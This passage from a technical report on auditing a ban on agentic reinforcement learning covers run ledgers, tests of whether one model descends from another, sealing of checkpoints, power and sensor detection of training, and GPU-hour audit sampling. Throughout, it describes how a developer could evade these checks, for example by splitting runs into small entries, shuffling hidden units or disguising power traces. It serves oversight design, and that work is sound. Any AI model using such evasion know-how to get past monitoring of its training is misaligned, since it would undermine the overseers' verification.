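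3. The auditor adds up the GPU-hours along the chain, starting from the finished base model, and judges the total as one run.

Suppose the suspect run's seven jobs appear in the ledger as four ablations, a stability test and two failed runs. Each job started from the checkpoint where the previous one stopped, so together they are one run of 550,000 GPU-hours, even though each entry looks ordinary on its own. The "ablation" labels also don't fit, because an ablation compares variants that start from the same point, and these four jobs each continued the last. Joining the entries also changes the odds that a random sample will include the run.

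Thousands of experiments may start from one base model, so chains can branch. Adding up the whole tree would attribute all of those experiments to every product, so the auditor should count only a single path to each product. That count can understate the developer's effort. If the developer trained four variants at each stage and continued only the best, the path would still total 550,000 GPU-hours, but the developer would have used 2.2 million. The auditor should therefore list the discarded variants beside the path.

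Even converting a checkpoint to a different number format changes its hash and breaks the chain. The developer should therefore log conversions too, and the auditor should ask about any starting checkpoint that no earlier entry produced.

### Four routes into a product

An experiment's results can reach a product in several ways, and each needs a different record.

| Route | What the later model takes | Record that would reveal it |
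|---|---|---|
| Continued training | All the weights | Starting checkpoint of the later job |
| Initialisation | Some layers, or a cut-down copy, as starting values for a different model | Entry for the program that copied or cut the weights |
| Merging | A weighted average of several models' weights | List of the merge's inputs and their proportions |
| Training on saved rollouts | Text of another model's attempts | Hash of the dataset and of the model that generated it |

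Merging models or cutting one down takes little computation, and ordinary processors can do both. A ledger limited to jobs on AI chips would miss this work, so the ledger should cover every program that writes a checkpoint. Developers selling in Europe may need much of this information anyway, because the European Commission counts the compute behind merged and reused weights.

Saved rollouts are the easiest output to lose track of, because engineers filter, shorten and rewrite datasets before training on them, and each version has a new hash. The ledger therefore also needs an entry for each data processing step, with a list of its input files.

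### What a failed run leaves behind

A pretraining run that fails early leaves little of use, because it started from random weights and has learned only the basics of language. A run that fails later can leave more. SmolLM3's engineers restarted training after a trillion tokens, and the weights they abandoned were probably a usable small model.

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already works, so every checkpoint is a working model too. Gains also tend to come early. Suppose a run follows the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, with $B = 1$, and reaches half the possible gain after a quarter of its planned compute. If the developer abandons the run after half the planned compute and labels it "failed", the last checkpoint still has five-sixths of the improvement that the full run would have given.

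In 2022 Meta published the training logbook for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights that it trained on 992 GPUs. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. When the loss (the model's prediction error) rose sharply, engineers lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint. A run ledger would list this training as a long chain of mostly failed jobs ending in a released model.

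In a more recent case, SmolLM3's engineers noticed that the model was scoring lower than expected on evaluations and traced the problem to random seeds in the code that split the model across GPUs. An auditor who looked only for a spike in the loss might have doubted their explanation.

The evidence an auditor should ask for depends on the reason the developer gives:

| Claimed reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
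|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A failed server test around the time the job ended | No logged fault, or healthy servers and no attempt to resume |
| Unstable training | A jump in the loss or a collapse in reward before the stop | Smooth curves to the end |
| Poor result | Evaluation scores below the target in the original plan | A last checkpoint that meets the target |
| Change of plan | A dated decision, after which the team starts other work | A new job that continues from the last checkpoint |

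A developer could invent a training curve, so the auditor should recalculate a few of its points. For pretraining, the auditor would run a saved checkpoint on the logged data and compare the loss with the curve. For reinforcement learning, the auditor would give the checkpoint some of the same tasks and score its attempts. At INTELLECT-3's rate of about three minutes of GPU time per attempt, 1,000 attempts would take at most 50 GPU-hours.

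The same attempts can show whether the run improved the model. If the last checkpoint completes many more agent tasks than the starting one, the developer has a better agent, even if something went wrong afterwards. Reward curves are a poor substitute for this test because a flaw in the scoring rule can let a model's reward rise while its ability falls.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

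An auditor who lacks records or doubts them can test the weights themselves for evidence that one model descends from another. Researchers developed most of these tests to catch people who copy public models, which is easier than the auditor's task.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) presents a test of whether two models began from the same random weights. Each layer of a neural network contains many hidden units, whose order makes no difference to what the network computes. Two models that started separately would therefore share an order only by chance. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the pairs line up (the first unit with the first, the second with the second) much more often than chance allows, the models are related. The test gives an exact p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at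 least that closely.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had gone through 750 billion tokens of further training. Shuffling the hidden units would defeat the test, so they built another that compares how units match up in two linked parts of each layer. It doesn't give exact p-values, but it still worked on a model after they had retrained one of its layers from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes and identified which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 models, so it is suitable for the initialisation route.

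Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the shuffling problem by multiplying each layer's input and output weights together, which gives a product that shuffling doesn't change. They then compare the parts of these products that are particular to one model. In small models with about 30 million weights, every descendant scored at least 0.855 and no unrelated model scored above 0.004. Heavy retraining weakens the signal. CodeLlama, which Meta made by extensively retraining Llama 2, scored only 0.336, though seven unrelated models were all close to zero. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also warns that long continued training and structured pruning limit tests based on weights, and proposes comparing the models' internal computations instead.

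Deliberate evasion may also reduce performance only slightly. In one of Thakur and Khoury's experiments on very small networks, an attacker lowered the score to the detection threshold with a 1.5% loss in performance. Getting it reliably below the threshold led to a 12% loss.

The bigger problem for an auditor is that nearly all of a developer's recent models may come from the same base model. Both tests would then correctly show that a product is related to the suspect run, but they would also show that it is related to every permitted experiment on that base. The auditor couldn't use either test to tell whether the product was built from the suspect run or only shares its base.

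Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, come closest to solving this. They treat each model as a point in the space of all possible weights and bring in a third model from the same family. Let $u_i$ and $u_j$ be the changes that training made to a parent's weights to produce models $i$ and $j$. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the two changes and $\lambda$ the length of $u_i$ divided by that of $u_j$. Seen from the parent, the directions to the two children have cosine $\rho$. Seen from child $i$, the directions to the parent and to $j$ have cosine

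$$\frac{\lambda - \rho}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1 - 2\lambda\rho}}$$

Separate training runs usually change the weights in unrelated directions, so $\rho$ is close to zero. If the changes are equal in length, the cosine is then about 0 when measured from the parent and 0.71 when measured from the child, so the model with the lower value is the parent.

On 176 public language models from 16 families, this method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions, and in 91.4% for models trained on preferences, including by reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned five models three times in succession and recovered the order every time. Telling a parent and child from two siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each kind of pair) of 82.4%. If the error rate were the same for both kinds, an auditor comparing one product with 200 unrelated leftover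 checkpoints from the same base would get about 35 false alarms.

An auditor usually knows the base model, so comparing changes from it should help. If a developer trained a product from the suspect run's last checkpoint, the product's total change from the base includes the suspect run's change. If the later training moved the weights as far as the suspect run did, but in an unrelated direction, the cosine between the suspect run's change and the product's total change would be 0.71. If it moved them ten times as far, the cosine would be 0.10. The average between siblings in Li and colleagues' data was 0.02, so even 0.10 might stand out.

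But Li and colleagues used models from more than 80 organisations. Models from one company share data and methods, so their changes probably point in more similar directions. The researchers found that the signal is weaker when two models' changes point in similar directions, or when one change is small compared with the other. They didn't test deliberate tampering.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) estimates how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. A merged model's weights are close to a weighted average of its parents' weights, so the method finds the proportions, adding up to one, that best reproduce a sample of the merged weights. For Monarch-7B, whose creator had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The method needs a list of possible parents and gives misleading proportions if a true parent is missing from it. An auditor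 would therefore need the leftover checkpoints from experiments as candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) also covers models with several sources, and aims to find all of them with a chosen level of confidence.

Some tests work without access to weights, which matters if a developer refuses to share them. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random prompts and count how often they choose the same next token. They conclude that one comes from the other only if the two agree significantly more often than the tested model agrees with each of a set of unrelated models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90–95% of the relationships they reported were correct, and they found 80–90% of those that existed. The test would separate siblings poorly, because it relies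 on derived models behaving alike. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reconstructs whole family trees from the probabilities that models assign to text, using the fact that a child inherits its parent's fit to the parent's training examples. An auditor with the ledger would know what those examples were.

The ledger would also help with the method in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which uses the order of a model's training data. The tests are exact but somewhat resource-intensive.

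### When only data or ideas move

Comparing weights can't reveal that a model learned from another model's outputs. Thakur and Khoury's score for such models averaged 0.002, about the same as for unrelated models, and Zhu and colleagues define models trained this way as independent. A developer could train an agent, save its best rollouts and fine-tune a clean copy of the base model on them. In a weight comparison, the resulting model would look like any other descendant of the base model.

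Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look instead for the effect on the model's predictions. They measure how much the probability of each possible teacher's text increased between an earlier checkpoint and the later model. The teacher whose text shows the largest increase is the likely source. With this method, they correctly identified the teacher, out of ten candidates, for all seven real models they tried. In an experiment with a small model, 32 training examples were enough.

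An audit would suit this method in one respect, because the ledger identifies the right earlier checkpoint. But the method also needs the teacher's full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only the final answers, they identified none of the seven teachers. An auditor would therefore want the complete rollouts, or access to the agent to generate new ones.

Deciding whether a model had any of the candidate teachers was less reliable, with accuracy falling to 60.5% when the detection threshold was set on other teachers. Rawat and colleagues also studied models fine-tuned on a single teacher's solutions, mostly to mathematics problems, and left close relatives of the tested model out of the candidates. But within one company, the forbidden agent and the permitted models might all be close relatives. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025), which traces a model's reasoning back to its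 teacher, likewise reports identifying the teacher only to some extent.

The content of a dataset may not reveal its origin either. In "subliminal learning", a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs are unrelated to the trait. For example, a model trained on number sequences can come to like cats if the model that generated the sequences was told to love cats. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original model, which is normal inside one company.

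It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. A liking for cats is also very different from skill at long tasks. Still, recording which model generated each dataset takes little effort and would spare auditors having to judge the data by its content.

No test on a finished model can detect that its developer learned something from a forbidden experiment. To turn that knowledge into an agent, though, the developer would have to train another model by agentic reinforcement learning, and that run would need its own ledger entry. The later run could be much smaller than the experiments behind it, as Ai2's final reinforcement learning runs were.

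### What to do with leftover checkpoints

An auditor who watches a developer delete the checkpoints of an abandoned agentic run still can't be sure that no one will use them, because there may be another copy. A model with 32 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. Deletion also removes evidence, since an auditor can't compare a later product with a deleted checkpoint it may have been built from.

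Keeping a fingerprint would reduce that loss. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints contain samples and summary statistics of the weights and take up about 1.5 megabytes, far too little to reconstruct a model. An auditor could compute one before the deletion and compare it with later products. But shuffling a model's hidden units would defeat most of the fingerprint's measurements. Rawat and colleagues' method also wouldn't work on a fingerprint, because it needs text generated by the model.

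In sealed storage, the developer encrypts the checkpoints, and the developer and auditor each hold half of the key, so neither can open them alone. If the suspect run saved a 64-gigabyte checkpoint every 50 updates, all 55 would need only about 3.5 terabytes. Sealing doesn't rule out a secret copy, but it preserves checkpoints for the auditor to compare with a suspicious product.

Inspection means running the checkpoints on agent tasks. It is the only one of these options that shows what the run produced, but it also exposes the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest using small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, though they list building them as work still to be done.

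Routinely deleting checkpoints would also harm research. Zhu and colleagues checked their tests for false alarms on four successive checkpoints of two separately trained models, and Rawat and colleagues saved a model every 16 examples to see when a teacher became detectable. Safety researchers also need intermediate checkpoints to find out when in training a dangerous behaviour appeared, and failed runs may be the best place to look.

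A reasonable rule would have the auditor fingerprint the weights from failed pretraining runs, then let the developer keep or delete them. For failed reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, the auditor would inspect the last checkpoint and a few earlier ones, then seal them all for as long as the developer trains models from the same base. Researchers could still apply to both sides to unseal them.

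## Telling agentic reinforcement learning from other experiments

An auditor has to work out which jobs were agentic reinforcement learning before they can seal and inspect the right checkpoints. The clearest evidence is in a job's code, settings and saved rollouts. Readings from power meters and other sensors are harder for a developer to falsify, but the published studies use them to tell training from inference. That does little to identify agentic reinforcement learning, because most of a laboratory's other experiments are training too.

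### One step of agentic training

A cluster doing agentic reinforcement learning repeats a cycle of five parts, often thousands of times:

1. Rollout servers, which run the current model, receive a batch of tasks and begin generating text. They usually attempt each task several times so that the algorithm can compare the attempts.
2. When the model writes a tool call, such as a command to run a program, the software sends it to an environment, often an isolated virtual computer on ordinary processors. The environment returns the result, and the model continues from there.
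3. A scoring program rewards each finished rollout, for example by running tests on the model's code or asking another model to judge it.
4. Training servers use these rewards to adjust the weights.
5. The training servers send the new weights to the rollout servers, which use them for the next batch.

Reinforcement learning without tools follows the same cycle minus the second part, as *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes it.

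*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) tested three of the ways developers can divide generating rollouts and training among chips. In the simplest, the same chips alternate between the two tasks. In the second, one group of chips generates and another trains, and each waits for the other. In the third, both groups work at once, and the training group uses rollouts from a slightly older version of the model.

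Each part of the cycle leaves traces that an auditor can look for:

| Part of the cycle | Code and configuration | Network traffic | Chip use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Text-generation software inside a training job; number of attempts per task | Prompts in, finished text out | Resembles serving users |
| Environments and tools | List of tools, limit on turns, software for the environments | Many short exchanges with ordinary processors or the web | GPUs may wait while tools run |
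| Scoring | Tests, a scoring formula or a judge model | Finished rollouts go to the scorer | Little, unless a model does the judging |
| Weight update | Optimiser; a loss that includes the reward | Heavy exchange among training servers | Bursts of training between waits |
| Copying weights | Instruction to reload the model after each update | Bursts as large as the model | Short pause in generation |

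Copying weights to the rollout servers probably leaves the most distinctive trace in network traffic. Suppose the suspect run trained a model with 32 billion weights, stored at two bytes each. Every update would send 64 gigabytes to each copy of the model on the rollout servers. Over 2,750 updates, each copy would receive 176 terabytes, in bursts about 25 minutes apart. A pretraining run may also send checkpoints to other servers for evaluation, but usually much less often. But if the same chips both generate and train, the weights may never leave the server, and a network tap between servers would not detect the copying.

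Tool calls can also generate a lot of traffic. INTELLECT-3's training used batches of 4,096 rollouts and allowed up to 200 turns in software tasks, so a batch made up entirely of these tasks could produce about 800,000 tool calls.

Most of the chips in such a run do the same work as chips that serve customers. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues list 68,500 GPU-hours for generating rollouts and 27,400 for training on them, so generation took 71% of the GPU-hours. The generating GPUs drew an estimated 600 watts each, while the training GPUs averaged only 130 to 220 watts because they were mostly waiting. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that rollouts took 84% of reinforcement learning time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. A sensor on one randomly chosen chip would therefore most likely record inference.

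### Which jobs look alike

Agentic reinforcement learning combines features that other jobs have separately.

| Job | Generates text in volume | Updates weights | What the update depends on | Uses tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining ablation | No | Yes | Fixed text | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | Yes | Fixed examples | Only in the examples |
| Evaluation | Yes | No | – | Sometimes |
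| Synthetic data generation | Yes | No | – | Sometimes |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | Yes | Yes | Scores of the model's own attempts | No |
| Agentic reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Scores of the model's own attempts | Yes, over several steps |

A pretraining ablation is the easiest experiment to tell apart from agentic reinforcement learning, because it reads through a fixed dataset and keeps its chips busy. Olmo 3's pretraining drew 620 to 649 watts per GPU, and supervised fine-tuning drew 560 to 660 watts. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) recorded sharp drops in power whenever a fine-tuning job saved a checkpoint, but no large periodic drops during steady serving. Low power alone doesn't identify reinforcement learning, since Olmo 3's preference optimisation, which generates nothing while it trains, drew only 272 to 361 watts.

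Testing an agent looks almost exactly like the rollout half of training one. Both can use the same servers, tools and scoring programs, as can a job that records agents' attempts as synthetic data. But reinforcement learning loads new weights after each update, while an evaluation normally uses one checkpoint throughout. If the rollout servers logged a hash of the weights whenever they loaded a model, an auditor could tell the two apart without reading any of the text.

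Reinforcement learning on single answers is the hardest to distinguish from agentic reinforcement learning. Both involve rollouts, scores, updates and copied weights, and both may run on the same software. They differ only in the environment and the number of steps, which the auditor has to find in the job's settings and rollouts.

### What the sensing studies found

Four studies from 2026 tested whether an outsider could recognise training from physical signals. Their instruments ranged from counters inside the chip to a meter on a whole data centre.

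In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier to decide whether each run was training. The classifier used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. It detected 43% to 87% of the hardest disguised workloads, which it had not seen before. The method also assumes that the operator can't forge the readings, and ensuring that would require secure hardware.

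They also tried a simpler test, based on how much arithmetic a job does for each byte it moves to or from memory. It failed because 101 of 286 non-training set-ups fell within the range for training. The classifier did better because it used patterns over time.

A sensor outside the chip doesn't rely on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. The best sign of training was the optimiser step, which changes the weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the current is quieter than during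 the calculations around it. They also disguised training in four ways. The classifier caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the optimiser step raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

Kimpson used the same GPU model and a similar probe, but trained the detector only on declared work, so that it flagged anything different. The 23.4 hours of recordings included 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, and the detector caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. All the AI workloads used one small model with 168 million weights.

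A meter on the whole facility would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting large training runs from the rhythm of their power use. In these runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. On simulated five-minute power traces with at least two meter readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the most effective disguises raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

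None of the four studies tested reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training runs were supervised training, fine-tuning and disguised versions of ordinary training. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson recorded fine-tuning, and the facility study simulated training and fine-tuning with a regular rhythm. Sharma and colleagues measured power during reinforcement learning, but to save energy rather than to identify reinforcement learning, and their runs involved no tools.

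The results may not carry over. Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made contained at least one complete optimiser step. At INTELLECT-3's pace of 1,500 seconds per update, with one optimiser step per update, a five-second recording made at a random moment would catch the step about once in 300 tries. Continuous recording would help on the training chips, but the rollout chips run no optimiser steps. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings were of a model reading text without writing any, so their classifier was never trained on rollouts.

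The facility meter has a similar problem, because Kimpson and colleagues search for rhythms with a period of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, and a full cycle of reinforcement learning can take hundreds of times longer. The chips that do the training may show a faster rhythm while working, but they are a minority and are idle for much of the run.

### Experiments are training too

Even a perfect training detector would not solve the auditor's problem. In the facility study's simulation, one large job, either training or inference, has nine-tenths of the data centre's peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the other tenth. The question there is whether a training run has replaced a service that should be running inference.

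By contrast, an alarm for training would sound nearly all the time at a laboratory that mostly experiments. The example developer assigns 95 million GPU-hours to jobs, and 67 million of them go to final runs, experiments and failed runs, much of which is permitted training. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would also pick up permitted fine-tuning and small training runs, and that large batches of evaluations can produce a similar rhythm.

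Learning what declared work looks like doesn't avoid this, because a laboratory that declares training has to include it in the reference recordings. When Kimpson added full fine-tuning runs to the data that defined normal work, the monitor stopped flagging other full fine-tuning runs once those runs made up 7% of the data. Kimpson meant this to represent an operator who corrupts the recordings, but an honest declaration of training would have the same effect. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, because the monitor flagged a run that discarded every weight update as readily as real training.

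Sensors are more useful where no training should happen. The example developer's 28 million GPU-hours of data generation and evaluation shouldn't change any weights, so signs of training there would need an explanation. The auditor would first have to calibrate the detector on the laboratory's own work. When Kimpson tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, one labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training.

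Power readings could also contradict a ledger entry. Suppose the developer recorded the suspect run, on 480 GPUs, as a pretraining ablation. If the run behaved like Olmo 3's pretraining, all 480 GPUs would each draw about 620 to 650 watts. If it behaved like Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, about 343 would each draw 600 watts and the other 137 would each draw 130 to 220. Meters on individual servers should detect the difference.

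Nobody appears to have tried this test, and a mismatch could have innocent causes. For example, Sharma and colleagues cut the energy used per training token by up to 28%, with less than 1% loss of speed, just by running chips more slowly. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses power only to put an upper limit on how much computation could have taken place, not to identify its type. Reinforcement learning already mixes training and inference, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to separate as they grow more alike.

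### Reading the job itself

An auditor therefore has to examine what each suspicious job did. There seems to be no published procedure for this, but the run ledger and the draft declaration rule suggest one:

1. Check whether the job changed any weights. The auditor looks for an optimiser in the code and compares the hashes of the first and last checkpoints. If nothing changed, the job was probably evaluation or data generation, and the remaining question is whether a later job trained on its outputs.
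2. Find the reward. The auditor checks whether a score for the model's own attempts enters the loss and, if so, traces it back to the program, person or model that gave it. For fixed examples, the auditor asks whether anyone chose them by score.
3. Find the environment. The settings should list the tools, the limit on turns and the software that answers the model's actions.
4. Count the steps and tools in the saved rollouts, separately for each kind of task.
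5. Compare the answers with the purpose that the developer recorded before the run.

The fourth step needs actual rollouts because the model may have taken fewer turns than its limit of 200. A program could count the steps in all 11 million of the suspect run's rollouts and classify any with an action, a response and another action as multi-step. The auditor would then read a few hundred at random to check the count. If 1% of the rollouts were multi-step, a random sample of 300 would have a $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, chance of including at least one.

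Counting by task matters because one run can mix many kinds of task, as INTELLECT-3's did. If 5% of a run's tasks took 40 steps and the rest took one, the average would be just under three steps, which would hide the long tasks.

The suspect run should be easy to compare with its stated purpose, because there is no reason for a pretraining ablation to update weights using scores from multi-step tasks. The developer might say that the tools and scoring programs were used for routine evaluation of checkpoints during training. The auditor would then check whether the scores were used in the loss or only reported.

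All this assumes that the code in the ledger is the code that ran. The ledger's hashes can't prove that, so the auditor may need to re-run part of the job. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests for code and data designed to mislead such partial re-runs. They also propose interviewing staff. An auditor could ask two members of the team separately what the tasks were and how the model earned its rewards. Interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how well staff complicit in a violation can lie.

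### Borderline cases

Applied to some less obvious jobs, the draft declaration rule gives these results:

| Job | Reward affects the weights | Multi-step task | Declaration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics training scored on one final answer | Yes | No | No |
| The same training with a program the model can run and respond to | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing one tool call, which a program checks for errors | Yes | No | No |
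| Choosing the next action at one point in a recorded long task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Talking to a simulated customer | Yes | Arguable | Yes, until the parties decide |
| Imitating people's recorded use of tools, with no selection by score | No | Yes | No |
| Testing an existing agent | No | Yes | No |
| Training an agent to study how it misbehaves | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In single-answer mathematics, each attempt is one action, however long it is, because the model receives nothing from outside until it has finished. Long rollouts can still make this training look agentic. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average, and up to 32,768. The training may well make a model more capable when someone later gives it tools. If the parties find that unacceptable, they should change the promise, because an auditor who stretched the definition to include such training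 would be penalising a developer for something the rules allowed.

Research on tool use is harder to classify. Training a model to write one correctly formatted tool call teaches a skill that agents need, but the task ends after that call. If researchers instead take recordings of long software tasks, stop each at a random point, and reward the model for choosing a good next action, every rollout still has a single step, but the model is learning to carry out the long task piece by piece. Counting steps per rollout would miss this, so the auditor should check where the prompts came from and count the steps in the original task. For the simulated customer, the question is whether a conversation partner counts as an environment. The customer's replies change what the model has to do next, so declaring the run is the safer choice, and the parties can still permit a declared run.

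For a safety experiment, the auditor should first ask whether the researchers need to train an agent or only run one. A team testing a security monitor can often use an existing agent without changing its weights, but a team studying whether rewards teach agents to cheat has to train one. The developer should ask for permission before that kind of training run, and the parties could require a small model, a limit on GPU-hours and sealed checkpoints.

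The auditor can also check whether the run fits its safety purpose. An experiment on cheating should include tasks where the agent can cheat, and the researchers should have measured how often it did. If they recorded only how many bugs the agent fixed, the run looks much more like an attempt to build a better agent.

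## Choosing which experiments to check, and checking them

An auditor might have time to examine the code, settings and rollouts of a few hundred runs a year, but the example developer's experimental pool could contain about 65,000. If the auditor picked 100 runs uniformly at random, the sample would have a 0.15% chance of including the suspect run, even though that run used 1% of the pool's GPU-hours. Financial auditors have the same difficulty, because a company's accounts often contain a few very large payments among thousands of small ones.

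### Sampling by GPU-hours

Their solution is monetary-unit sampling, which appears in IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the sampling standard of Ireland's audit regulator. The auditor selects individual units of money, then examines whichever invoice or balance contains each one. A €10,000 invoice therefore has 100 times the chance of a €100 invoice. An auditor of experiments can do the same with GPU-hours:

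1. Put the runs in random order and number their GPU-hours from 1 to 55 million.
2. Divide 55 million by the number of selections. For 100 selections, this gives an interval of 550,000.
3. Draw a random number from 1 to 550,000. Select that GPU-hour and every 550,000th one after it.
4. Examine each run that contains a selected hour.

If the interval is $I$, a run of $h$ GPU-hours is selected with probability $\min(1, h/I)$. The suspect run used 550,000 GPU-hours, so it always contains a selected hour. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which covers audits of EU regional and social funds, requires auditors who use this method to check every item larger than the interval.

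The chance of selecting any of this work is lower if the ledger splits it into many small entries. Each of 100 scattered entries of 5,500 GPU-hours has a 1% chance of selection, so the chance of selecting at least one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Tripling the number of selections raises this to about 95%.

| Forbidden work in the pool | Chance of a hit, 100 selections | Chance of a hit, 300 selections |
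|---|---|---|
| One entry of 550,000 GPU-hours | 100% | 100% |
| The same hours in 7 equal, scattered entries | 66% | 98% |
| The same hours in 100 equal, scattered entries | 63% | 95% |
| One run of 55,000 GPU-hours | 10% | 30% |
| One run of 4,100 GPU-hours | 0.7% | 2% |

If the auditor joins entries into chains before drawing the sample, a chain counts as one run, and the auditor is again certain to select this one. Joining doesn't help with a small run that isn't part of a chain. The auditor would need 1,000 selections to be sure of including a lone run of 55,000 GPU-hours, and would almost certainly miss a run the size of the coding run in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, shown in the last row.

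The first step randomizes the order of the list because the sampling interval could otherwise match a pattern in it, as IAASA warns. If the 100 small entries sat exactly 550,000 GPU-hours apart, the draw would select all of them or none, and the chance of selecting at least one would fall from 63% to 1%.

If 300 selections reveal no violation, the auditor can be about 95% confident that forbidden training took up less than 1% of the pool (550,000 GPU-hours). Lowering that limit to 55,000 GPU-hours would take about 3,000 selections. Financial auditors decide in advance how large an error in the accounts they can tolerate. A ban on agentic training allows no violations in principle, but the parties still have to decide how large a run they are willing to miss, because that determines the cost of the audit.

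### When to draw the sample

The developer should finalise the ledger and give the auditor a hash of it before anyone draws the random number. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking that researchers carried out the training they report, takes a similar precaution within a single run. It bases its random choices on a value that doesn't yet exist when the researcher commits to the records, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. This prevents the researcher from knowing beforehand which parts will be checked.

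A yearly draw would force the developer to keep every run's checkpoints for up to a year. In *SciCheck*, the researcher commits to the checkpoints after each pass through the data, keeps the ones drawn for checking and deletes the rest. An auditor of experiments could similarly draw a sample every month, after which the developer could delete most of the unselected material, keeping only what the rules for failed runs require. The same interval of 550,000 GPU-hours would give eight or nine selections a month. A chain that continued into the next month would have to carry its total of GPU-hours forward. Otherwise, a long run could stay below the interval by being split across two months.

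Some selected runs will have missing records. Under IAASA's standard, an auditor who can't test an item by any suitable method must count it as an error. The European Commission lets auditors replace or exclude such items in exceptional cases. IAASA's rule is better for this audit, because otherwise a developer could avoid a check on a run by losing its checkpoints. IAASA does allow a replacement when the test doesn't apply to an item, such as a voided cheque. An auditor could reasonably treat a job that crashed before its first weight update the same way.

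All the percentages above assume that the auditor recognises agentic reinforcement learning in any run the sample includes. If the auditor has only an 80% chance of doing so, the chance of catching the single large run falls from 100% to 80%. For the 100 small entries with 300 selections, it falls from 95% to about 91% if the auditor's mistakes are independent. It falls to 76% if the entries share the same false description and the auditor therefore recognises either all of them or none. IAASA calls the risk of such mistakes "non-sampling risk", and a larger sample does not reduce it.

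### Selecting suspicious runs

An auditor can also choose some runs for a reason. The European Commission's regulation lets auditors set aside a group of items to check in full, chosen for their size or on professional judgement. For agentic training, four kinds of run deserve priority:

| Kind of run | Why it deserves a check | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large runs and chains | They could have trained a capable agent | A scaling experiment, like ScaleRL's largest run |
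| Runs that used tools or environments | Agentic training needs them | Evaluation of an existing agent |
| Runs that started from the newest model | The best starting point gives the best agent | Most post-training research starts there too |
| Runs whose results nobody used | A real experiment should inform a decision | A disappointing result that nobody wrote up |

The auditor should check the last row most carefully. A large ablation should have left a comparison, a report or a follow-up experiment. If a team spent 550,000 GPU-hours on an ablation and nobody discussed the outcome, the auditor should ask why the developer paid for it. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest checking whether a company's declared work makes sense given its goals. Their example is an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

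Targeted checks leave the auditor with fewer random ones. If the auditor used 100 of 300 examinations for suspicious runs, the other 200 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of the 100 small entries, down from 95%. That loss seems acceptable because targeting could find a small run that random selection would almost certainly miss. But the auditor can't generalize clean results from hand-picked runs to the rest of the pool. IAASA likewise applies the results from one group of items only to that group.

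Random selection still works when the developer knows the method, but a developer that knows the targeting criteria can keep its runs from meeting them. Baker and colleagues propose publishing some details of a verification scheme, so that outsiders can test it, and keeping other details secret. The auditor could publish the sampling rule and keep the targeting criteria private.

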